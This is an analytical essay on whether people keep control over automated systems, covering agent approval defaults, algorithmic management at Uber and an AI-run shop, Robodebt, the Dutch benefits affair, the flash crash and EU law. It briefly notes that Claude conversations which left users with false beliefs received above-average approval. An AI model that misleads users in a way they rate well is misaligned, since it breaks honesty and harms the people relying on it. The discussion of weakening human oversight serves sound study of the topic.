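Anthropic has since stopped asking users by default to approve each step on most of its plans. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it reports that users approved 97% of requests and argues that such review can become a habit. That may be true, but a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Anthropic also says that the automatic mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. If so, manual review gave users formal authority over each step without making them any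 safer.

Users can switch the requests back on, but many probably won't. Paul Jones, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina, observed in Pew Research Center's report on human agency that people can override a search engine's default settings but mostly don't. If the same is true of agents, how closely people supervise them depends more on the developer's choice of default than on most users' own choices.

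Work at Anthropic shows why people struggle to approve everything AI agents do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so some supervise their agents through monitoring software they build. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person.

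An AI developer is not a typical employer, but the figures fit the prediction by Kulveit and colleagues that firms which keep people in charge will be slower than those that don't. Four fifths of the delay comes from waiting for people, so the obvious way to speed up is to ask them less often.

### What experts and the public expect

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Pew and Elon University asked experts whether, by 2035, AI systems would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to people's lives. Of the 540 who took part, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

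This forecast is old, and its sample was not representative. Pew Research Center had emailed more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public, and only about one in twenty chose to respond, so the results have no margin of error and don't show what experts in general believed. If about 33 of the 540 respondents had answered differently, the majority would have switched. The question asked about *easy* control, so someone who expected people to keep control with some effort could still answer no. Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023) describes the 44% who answered yes as people who "hope or expect" that systems will allow it, which is not quite a prediction. Some who answered no, like Lunenfeld, thought people had rarely been in control anyway.

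The experts' reasons are more useful than the percentages. Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology policy institute, argued that a system that does not improve people's lives will fail because they will not use it. The ratings of Claude conversations are evidence against this, since users gave above-average approval to conversations that left them with false beliefs. Rich Miller, a technology executive, predicted that people would have an "illusion of control", believing that they were supervising AI that only assisted them. A user who approves 97% of requests might have this illusion if she does not read them carefully.

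Respondents to later surveys were also pessimistic. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025), another canvass, most of the 301 experts expected AI to have mostly negative effects on nine of twelve human traits, including people's willingness to think deeply and their confidence in their own abilities. About six months later, the center put the same questions to the public in an opinion survey. Far more people expected AI to harm human agency, defined as the ability to act independently in the world, than expected it to help. This survey is better evidence of public opinion, but it measured expectations for the coming decade, not whether people feel in control of AI in their own lives today.

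For the June 2026 index, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of their usage. Users who delegated more were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and autonomy at work over the next year. They also reported learning as much as other users, although Anthropic acknowledges that people can lose skills while feeling that they are learning. Like the Pew canvass, this survey does not represent the public. Only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

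### Comparing what people say with what they do

The members of the public who worry about losing control and the programmers who delegate to AI are largely different people, and no survey here followed the same person's opinions and habits over several years. This evidence therefore doesn't show that people complain about losing control and then give it away. Someone can also consistently fear for human agency in general and be content with her own assistant. Similarly, respondents to Anthropic's survey worried more, on average, about other people losing their jobs than about losing their own.

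Delegating something to AI also does not prove that a person is happy with the result or benefits from it. A randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that it does not improve their well-being.

People may also want more control over some tasks than others. When Anthropic asked its users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their work. More than half also wanted to work alongside AI on things that felt meaningful. A programmer who lets an agent run for 45 minutes without looking may be getting what she wants. The records give more cause for concern about someone who asks an assistant what to say to her husband, sends the answer word for word, and comes back to ask what to say next.

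## Studies of workplaces where software directs people

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pay, monitor, discipline or dismiss workers. People can stop using an AI assistant they dislike, but employees usually have to work with whatever software their employer chooses. If people are already mere instruments of systems they cannot change, this should be visible in workplaces that use algorithmic management. But a company owns the software, so the workers may be instruments of the company rather than of the software.

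### How many people software manages

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is depend on whom researchers ask. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of tool that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used at least one, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

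*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked 70,316 workers in all 27 EU countries whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things that managers normally do.

| What software does automatically | Share of EU workers affected |
|---|---|
| Sets their shifts | 24% |
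| Assigns their tasks | 21% |
| Awards them points or prizes for performance | 13% |
| Ranks them against colleagues | 12% |
| Gives them instructions they must follow | 10% |
| Can cancel their shifts if their rating is too low | 7% |
| Sets the pace of their work | 5% |
| Assigns them work according to customer ratings | 4% |

Both surveys could be right. A firm that uses software to set shifts for 20 of its 100 workers counts as a user in the OECD's survey, although the other 80 would say no. The OECD's definition also includes monitoring, so a firm can qualify just by recording working hours electronically.

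Firms use these tools less often for the decisions that can hurt workers most. Across the six countries, the OECD found that 23% of firms had tools to reward good performance and 14% had tools to sanction poor performance. For most people under algorithmic management, then, software sets a rota or a list of tasks that a human supervisor would otherwise have imposed.

This may be why Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found almost no relationship between algorithmic management and workers' autonomy, meaning their say over the order, method and speed of their work. The correlation was about −0.04, which means algorithmic management accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in autonomy between workers. But an average over millions of mild cases can hide a few severe ones. The roughly 2% of workers subject to every main type of digital monitoring and algorithmic management generally had worse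 conditions, with more stress and less autonomy. Their jobs may have been stressful before the software arrived, and the researchers do not claim that it caused the difference. The main analysis also leaves out self-employed people, including many who find work through apps.

### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines how software changes drivers' incomes over the years, which a single survey cannot show. It uses records from 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had used data protection law to demand their records from Uber, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

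Uber used to pay drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on place, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

The table gives average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation, before drivers paid for fuel, insurance and maintenance.

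| What counts as working time | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to and with passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Waiting for trips as well | £22.20 | £19.06 |

Pay fell by 3% on the first definition, which Uber prefers, and by 14% on the second, which an employment tribunal used. The figures imply that drivers spent about 40% of their time waiting before the change and about 47% after it. So most of the fall in hourly pay came from longer waits rather than lower pay for driving. Uber does not pay drivers to wait, so extra drivers on the app cost it very little. Some of the drivers who discussed the data with the researchers blamed a recruitment drive.

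Uber's median share of fares rose to 29%, although the mean stayed at 25% and Uber has said that its share remained stable. Uber now keeps a small share of some fares and loses money on others, which pulls the mean down. If it kept 29% of two fares and 17% of a third, for example, the mean would be 25% and the median 29%. Its share also tends to be largest when the fare is high. Before its other costs, Uber kept 38% more for each hour a driver spent on a trip than it did in 2020 to early 2022, although inflation may account for part of this.

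Among 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour after it and 21 earned more. Those who did better tended to accept more of the trips they were offered, but the difference was not large.

Binns and colleagues also argue that pay became less predictable. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on a later year's, using a score on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. However, a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, which weakens this evidence. A model trained on 2023 trips also predicted 2024 well, so drivers might eventually be able to learn the new system if Uber doesn't change it.

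The drivers were volunteers who had signed up with a campaigning organisation, and they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The study also cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of other changes in those years, such as in passenger demand or the number of drivers. A smaller American study, *FairFare* (2025), used data from 45 drivers and 76,625 rides. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received 55% of that, or $13.60, before tips. The companies did not necessarily keep the other 45%, because some of it may have gone to fees and taxes.

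A driver directed by Uber's software is a mere instrument only if the software ignores his interests and objections and he can neither change it nor leave. The software responds to the trips he completes, and it may also respond to his preferences, since Uber's chief executive has told investors that the company is focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". But software can track what someone wants without serving his interests. If the data showed that a driver would accept £8 for a trip, the software could stop offering him £10. The study does not show that Uber does this, but drivers would find it hard to tell if it did.

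A driver who objects alone has little effect. He can refuse a badly paid trip, but another driver will probably take it. One driver who complained about his share of a fare said Uber told him he had accepted the price, then closed the matter. Another said drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing because "we do not have any other option". That would satisfy the third condition if it were literally true, but drivers differ in how many options they have. A driver who still owes money on his car is much closer to being a mere instrument than one who drives on Saturdays for extra cash.

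Drivers have had more influence as a group. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld their status as workers, which gave them a right to the minimum wage. In December 2024 Uber began telling them each week what share of their fares it takes on average, but they still cannot see its share of the fare for any single trip.

Uber seems to be in control, rather than its software. The company decided to replace the fixed commission, remove fares from drivers' weekly reports and forbid drivers to ask passengers what they had paid. Its executives may not know why the software offered £9 for a particular trip, but they chose the software's aims and can replace it, as they did with the old payment system in 2023.

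### The shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has gone further and made software the manager. In April 2026 it gave an AI agent called Luna a corporate credit card and internet access to run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Another of its agents runs a café in Stockholm.

These agents hired their own staff. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, its agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop, who report to it. Customers with complaints also have to speak to Luna, by telephone.

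Luna was an unreliable manager. It failed to schedule any staff for the shop's second day, according to Moneywise, and once wrongly treated an Andon Labs employee as due at work early on a Sunday morning. Mistakes like these inconvenience workers, but they also make the software depend more on people to notice the problem and open the shop.

In August 2026 several news outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The details make the decision look much less like Luna's. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had written the shop's attendance policy, forgotten it, and looked it up only when told to. Andon Labs had asked Luna to review the worker's attendance. Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends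 First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.

The company said the worker's problems had continued despite repeated warnings and extra training. It is unclear whether Luna or a person gave those warnings. Luna suggested a formal warning as the first step, which would be odd if it had already given one, so the earlier warnings may have been informal or may have come from Andon Labs' staff.

Luna also had no legal power to dismiss anyone. Fortune reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. So the company held the formal authority, and it seems to have had most of the influence over the decision too, since it started the review, directed Luna to the rules and did not settle for Luna's first answer. It would have been more accurate for the headline to say that the company dismissed a worker after consulting its software.

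When hiring, the café's agent chose whom to interview, and an applicant it rejected at that stage may never have come to any person's attention. Andon Labs could overrule the agent much more easily about an employee it knew, such as one who was always late, than about an applicant it had never heard of.

By the three-part test, the shop's workers were not mere instruments. Luna may not have cared about their interests at all, but their employer guaranteed their pay, and the worker who was late for three quarters of their shifts received warnings and training before losing the job. Many human managers would have been less patient. However, these protections came from a research company running a public experiment, and a company that copied the arrangement to save money could leave them out.

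### People for hire, and how little work they get

Workers on RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, have no such employer. AI agents can use it to hire people for tasks that need a body. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives examples such as checking that a shop exists at an address, or finding a tree that looks dry and watering it.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 204 came through the ordinary website and 99 through channels meant for software. People may have posted some of the 99 using scripts, and software operating a browser may have posted some of the 204.

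The site had far more registered workers than places for them. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, while the 303 listings offered 12,049 places, or about one for every 45 workers. There were more places than listings because one listing could seek hundreds of people for the same small task. Only 37 listings had the status "completed", and 35 of those showed no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 97.4% of listings were wholly or partly filled, but this contradicts their table, in which more than half were still open. The 295 behind that percentage appears to be the number of workers taken on rather than the number of listings filled, which would be about one worker for every 41 places.

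Later evidence is similar. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) analysed 779 task listings from the end of May, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the listings, though some of those may still have led to work. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

The founder's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page mentions 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks. That revenue is the company's income, not the workers', and amounts to 4 cents per user. RentAHuman's home page advertises more than 787,000 profiles, only slightly more than the 776,000 sign-ups JURIST reported in July, but gives no figure for how many people have been paid.

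People on the site can ignore any task they dislike, so they do not meet the third condition for being merely instrumental. They are closer to being dispensable. The typical listing in February had 29 applicants, so refusing to photograph a shopfront for $25 would not have affected whoever wanted the picture.

Workers may not know whether they are working for a person. In February, the site's data recorded the requester as human for all 99 listings that came through automated channels. By May, 72 of the 779 listings had a label naming an agent or bot, and 676 had a human label. Users or the platform supplied these labels, so they are not proof of who controlled a task. Some action in the physical world was part of the request in 75% of the listings with an agent or bot label, compared with 45% of those with a human label. But the 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 requester names,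 so a few unusual customers could explain the difference.

As JURIST points out, an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be a party to a contract, so the worker's contract must be with the agent's developer, the company that uses it or the platform. Which of them it is matters a great deal to a worker who has done the task and not been paid.

### Managers who work with the software

Algorithmic management also changes the work of supervisors, who increasingly oversee the software that manages workers. Of the managers in the OECD survey, 60% said the tools meant they needed more analytical skills, such as interpreting data, and 32% said they needed more social skills. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) reports that another 2026 study found AI agents on company organisation charts, so some supervisors may soon have software as a subordinate as well as a tool.

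In the same survey, 60% of managers said that algorithmic management had improved their decisions, partly because it gave them more information and autonomy. If they are right, the software has shifted some influence to managers, perhaps at the expense of the people below them, which is evidence against the idea that automation takes control from everyone. But managers may overrate tools that make their own work easier, and they disagree about whether the tools reduce bias in decisions. American managers commonly think they do, while managers in Europe and Japan are more likely to think the tools make no difference or increase bias.

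Nearly two thirds of managers who used the tools also reported at least one problem. The most common, reported by 28%, was that nobody knew who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's reasoning. Like the benefits official who signs recommendations he has not had time to check, a supervisor with both problems is there to take the blame for wrong decisions.

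Even the manager is rarely a mere instrument. If she says that staff are leaving because of the rota, the company usually has reason to listen, because she knows things that aren't in the software and would take time to replace. This protects her only while her knowledge is useful. Some employees at Anthropic already supervise their AI agents through monitoring software, and a supervisor who sees only what such software shows can tell her employer less that it couldn't learn without her.

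Her position also differs from a driver's in who can overrule the software. If she can change a rota herself, she has some control over it. If she can only report the problem, the person who chose the software and its settings, usually someone more senior, has control.

### Whether the software or its owner is in control

An owner has clearly lost control of its software if it wants a different result and cannot get one. Neither Uber nor Andon Labs was in that position. Uber changed how it paid drivers nationwide within months, and Andon Labs got a different recommendation from Luna by giving it more guidance.

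The spread of algorithmic management also seems to result from people's choices. Software assigns tasks to 40% of workers in Poland but 7% in Greece, and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suspect that labour markets and institutions explain much of the variation between countries. Workers whom employers still need can sometimes keep the software out altogether. In the OECD survey, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that managers in Japan and the four European countries gave for not using the tools.

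Competition can limit owners' freedom, however. Kulveit and colleagues would expect it to push a company towards the cheapest software, even if its managers would rather treat workers better. Uber faces rivals, but its growing surplus per hour suggests that it had some room to pay drivers more. A small delivery firm that barely covers its costs might have none. Its owner could then switch the software off only by going out of business, and would have much less control than the law implies.

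An owner can also lose influence as the business grows. Andon Labs could study one dismissal carefully because it had one shop with a handful of staff. Suppose a company had 1,000 such shops, each agent proposed one dismissal a month, and head office had time to examine only 50 of them. If it approved the rest unread, the software would decide 95% of dismissals, even though the company's formal authority had not changed. Andon Labs' experiment therefore cannot show who would control a large chain.

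In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined an extreme case of this, which JURIST retells. A company gradually replaces its workers with machines, leaves its decisions to computers and buys back all its own shares, until it has no owner. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice. A driver for such a company might get the same app, the same pay and the same reply to his complaints as before. The difference would appear only when drivers went on strike or won a court case, because there would be no human owner to persuade.

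## What official inquiries and courts found about automated decisions

A driver who wants to know whether a person or a program dismissed him can seldom find out by asking the company. Judges and public inquiries have a better chance, because they can order organisations to hand over records and can question the people involved. Courts and inquiries have examined several cases in which automated decisions harmed people who could not stop those decisions.

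### How Robodebt created false debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Entitlement depended on claimants' income each fortnight, which they reported to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. The scheme took each person's earnings from tax records, which covered a longer period, divided them evenly between the fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported. According to a 2021 judgment of the Federal Court of Australia, if the two differed and the person did not explain why in time, the system treated the average as correct and sent them a debt notice.

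Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims unemployment benefit from January to June. She correctly reports that she has no income and receives the full benefit of $538.80 a fortnight, the rate for a single person in September 2017 (YourLifeChoices, 2017). Her employer's tax record shows earnings of $26,000 for the whole year. Robodebt would average this to $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights.

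The benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income between $104 and $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of $1,000 would reduce it by $75 plus $447.60, leaving $16.20. By this calculation, she was overpaid $522.60 in each of 13 fortnights and must repay $6,793.80, although she actually owes nothing. A 10% recovery fee, which the system at first added automatically if a person did not respond, would raise the total to $7,473.18.

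Something very similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student benefit. Uneven income like hers was normal. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the later public inquiry, reports on Austaxpolicy that at most 10% of benefit recipients with earnings, and under 3% of those on youth payments, had a stable income over the year. Averaging could also understate a real debt. The department had never estimated how often averaging caused either kind of error.

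### What officials stopped doing

Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), the comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. An officer asked the claimant for payslips and, if she had none, used legal powers to get payroll records from her employer. Guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried "every possible means" of finding out what she had actually earned.

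From July 2015, officers stopped asking employers and averaged the tax figure themselves if a claimant's answer was missing or incomplete. Software took over this work in 2016, and the department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, about 39 times as many as before. The false debts therefore came from a rule that officers had already applied by hand, and automation made it easy to apply that rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

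Claimants now had to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from six years earlier. One woman in Glenn's report, Ms H, had left a job in November 2010, but the tax record showed her working there all year. The system calculated that she owed $5,874.53. The business had changed owners several times, and she could not get her payslips. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, it told her this was her responsibility. A human officer reviewed her case and wrongly decided she had worked the full year. A debt collector demanded immediate payment. Centrelink eventually reduced the debt to zero.

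Glenn recommended clearer letters and more help with evidence, but concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. This was true only in that the software did its sums correctly. The law required actual fortnightly income, and Glenn did not examine in the report whether an estimate could lawfully replace it. The scheme continued for another two and a half years.

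### How Robodebt ended

People who appealed often won. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The department did not appeal these rulings to a court, which could have decided the question for everyone. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, repeatedly ruled that claimants did not have to supply payslips to avoid a debt, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). Each ruling helped the person who appealed, but the software kept sending the same notices to others.

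Amato's lawsuit stopped the scheme. In November 2019 the government agreed that her debt was invalid. By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It cancelled the debts, promised refunds, and in 2021 settled a class action for a further $112 million. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

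Then a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, obtained thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Beach (2026) quotes its main findings in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving a second settlement. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging, falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change, and was part of a package expected to save $1.7 billion.

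The new settlement provides up to $475 million in compensation, of which $35 million goes to the company that funded the legal challenge. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS, so the rest would come to roughly $3,500 each if shared equally. Most can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or claim more with evidence of greater harm, including up to $50,000 for psychiatric injury. The first payments are expected before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income testing*, and Beach's judgment puts the last ones in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Caulfield's (2026) *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* reports that the funder has since gone to the appeals court over its share. The court accepted that there were many documented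 deaths connected with the debts, so any payment comes too late for some families.

The people Robodebt targeted came close to being mere instruments. The government wanted money from them and was slow to respond to their objections, and they could not escape by giving up benefits, since many had stopped claiming years before. But some got their debts corrected individually, and one claimant's test case ended the scheme for everyone. They were also instruments of a government rather than of a machine with its own aims, since ministers and officials chose the rule, received the warnings and could have switched off the software at any time.

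### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. For much of the 2010s it accused thousands of them of fraud or serious error and demanded repayments that many could not afford. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

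From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefits, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials did not learn why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

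Officials and judges, not the model, determined the size of the demands. They read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the costs lost the entire allowance. Suppose care cost €10,000, the allowance covered €9,000, and the parent could document only €800 of her own €1,000. A proportionate rule might have cost her a fifth of the allowance, or €1,800, but under the strict reading she owed €9,000. Officials also acted on their own suspicions in 2014, when they stopped payments to about 300 families who used one childminding agency before establishing whether any particular family had done anything wrong.

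Without the model, fewer foreign parents would have come under scrutiny, but an honest mistake would still have ruined those who did. For years, human judges also failed to protect parents. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019 and later admitted that it should have changed its position sooner.

### What two failures can show about AI

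Neither scheme needed advanced AI. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system, and the commission described it as fixed business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The Dutch model learned from data, but it only chose files for people to examine. So a government can make people powerless with very simple software, as long as it is cheap to run and objecting is difficult.

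The effect of better software is harder to judge. A modern AI agent could have read Ms H's bank statements and noticed that her wages stopped in November. It could also have written a persuasive letter explaining why she owed the money anyway. What it did would have depended on instructions from a department that wanted savings.

Inquiries also cannot show how common such failures are, because governments set them up after something has gone badly wrong. Even within one department, the Ombudsman looked at only a small part of the work, because automated reviews of this kind produced about 127,000 of the 1.57 million debt notices sent in 2016, or 8%. Some failures may also never cause enough outrage for an inquiry, such as a system wrongly taking $20 from each of a million people.

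### The flash crash

Robodebt gave people weeks to object, though many did not understand what they had to do. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, much of the fall coming within minutes, and regained most of that loss almost as quickly. Most investors could not have worked out what was happening before prices recovered.

The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* nearly five months after the events. At 2:32 that afternoon, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size, which combined manual trading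 with programs that did consider price and time, had taken more than five hours.

High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. This raised the trading volume without adding real buyers. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, even though prices were already falling.

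At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the contract's price stabilised and then rose. Many individual shares kept falling for a while, and some traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash this one sale explains. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. But in the regulators' account, unlike in Robodebt, nobody wanted the result, and each program did roughly what its owner had asked. This makes the crash a small, real example of the runaway process Critch imagined, in which automated companies trade faster than regulators can follow.

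In June 2010 exchanges began pausing trading in any large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with limits on how far prices can move. Separate rules halt the whole market after very large falls, and did so four times in March 2020, for 15 minutes each. Halts can also cause problems, as on 24 August 2015, when nearly 1,300 of them in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what some of the funds were worth.

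Five seconds was too short for people to confer, so they controlled the market during the pause through a rule they had written earlier and a machine applied. They could also cancel trades afterwards, including sales of shares at one cent. Few other automated decisions allow such a remedy. A court cannot, for example, give someone back the years she spent in debt.

### The right to a human decision

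Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Neither Amato nor the Dutch parents could make much use of this right. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

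In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely closed a loophole that the word "solely" seemed to create, in which a lender could buy a score from another company, let an employee press the button and say that a human had decided. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave only a general outline, citing trade secrets, and said that lenders made the decisions. The German court handling her case observed that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

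The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have been answerable to the loan applicant, since the bank could not explain the score and the credit agency would not have made a decision. By the same reasoning, a software recommendation to refuse a disability claim could count as an automated decision if the official nearly always follows such recommendations.

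In February 2025 the court added that a person can demand an understandable explanation of how a company actually used her data. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of €10 a month. A company can still claim trade secrecy, but a regulator or court must then weigh that claim against the person's rights.

Uber drivers went to court after the company closed their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that staff had reviewed the cases, and a district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the appeal court found that there had been too little human involvement in some of the dismissals. Uber had not shown what its reviewers were qualified to judge or what they had done beyond confirming the software's finding, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. The court called the human part "not much more than a purely symbolic act". In a parallel case,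 it ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain how it used fraud scores and profiles of drivers' earnings.

The drivers did not get an explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to provide all the information it owed and set penalties of €584,000. The rulings still give Article 22 some force, because a company now has to show that a reviewer could have reached a different result and had the information to do so.

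The right under Article 22 has a more basic limit because it concerns who makes a decision, not the rule they apply. In the first year of Robodebt, human officers calculated the debts by averaging, so Article 22 would have given those claimants very little protection.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring, credit and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override it and stop it, and they must know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until as late as December 2027 for these uses. It is too new for courts to have settled what effective oversight means. In experiments, recruiters ignored a fair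 system as readily as a biased one, which suggests that the power to override will not be enough.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand written reasons and a review, and the company must reply within two weeks. It must also give its reviewers training and authority, and may not punish them for overruling the software. Without that protection, even when a human has to make the decision, a reviewer who fears for her job may approve whatever the software recommends. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so its effects are still unknown and will depend on how well each country enforces it.

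### What restored control, and whether it would work without people

| Case | What restored some control | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A test case in the Federal Court | 4 years and 4 months from the start of the scheme |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Pressure from journalists and members of parliament, and a new reading of the law by the highest court | About 5 years from the payment stops of 2014 |
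| Flash crash | An automatic pause in trading | About 13 minutes from the start of the large sale |
| SCHUFA | A ruling by the EU's highest court | Just over 2 years from the German court's request |
| Uber dismissals | An appeal court ruling | About 2½ years from the start of the case |

The exchange acted quickly because it had decided in advance when to stop and everyone in the market had an interest in stopping. In the other cases, someone with little money had to persuade an organisation to stop doing something it gained from. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, ran Amato's test case. Justice Murphy thought the separate class action could not have gone ahead unless a law firm had agreed to be paid only if it won.

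Some of these routes might work as well or better with automated reviewers. Terry Dwyer, a former government adviser on tax, wrote in a comment on Whiteford's article that 15 minutes with the legislation would have shown that annual averaging could never be right. An AI system that checked new government programs against the law could have raised that objection before the first letter was sent. AI could also have helped Ms H write her appeal. In the Dutch case, human judges applied a ruinous rule for years, so it is hard to argue that a machine would have been harsher.

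But the Australian government had already heard the objection from its own lawyers in 2014, and the tribunal raised it about 29 more times. The claimants needed someone who could make the department obey and whom the department could not reprogram, which rules out software that the department configures. Human reviewers also depend on the government to some extent, and the Australian government did not renew Carney's appointment in 2017.

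Independence also affects how many mistakes a review catches. Suppose a system wrongly decides 5 cases in 100, and a separate reviewer with her own evidence notices 4 of them, leaving 1. If the reviewer is instead a copy of the same system with the same data, it will probably make the same mistakes, and nearly all 5 will remain. An automated reviewer could avoid this if a different organisation built it and it could collect its own evidence, for example by asking an employer for payroll records.

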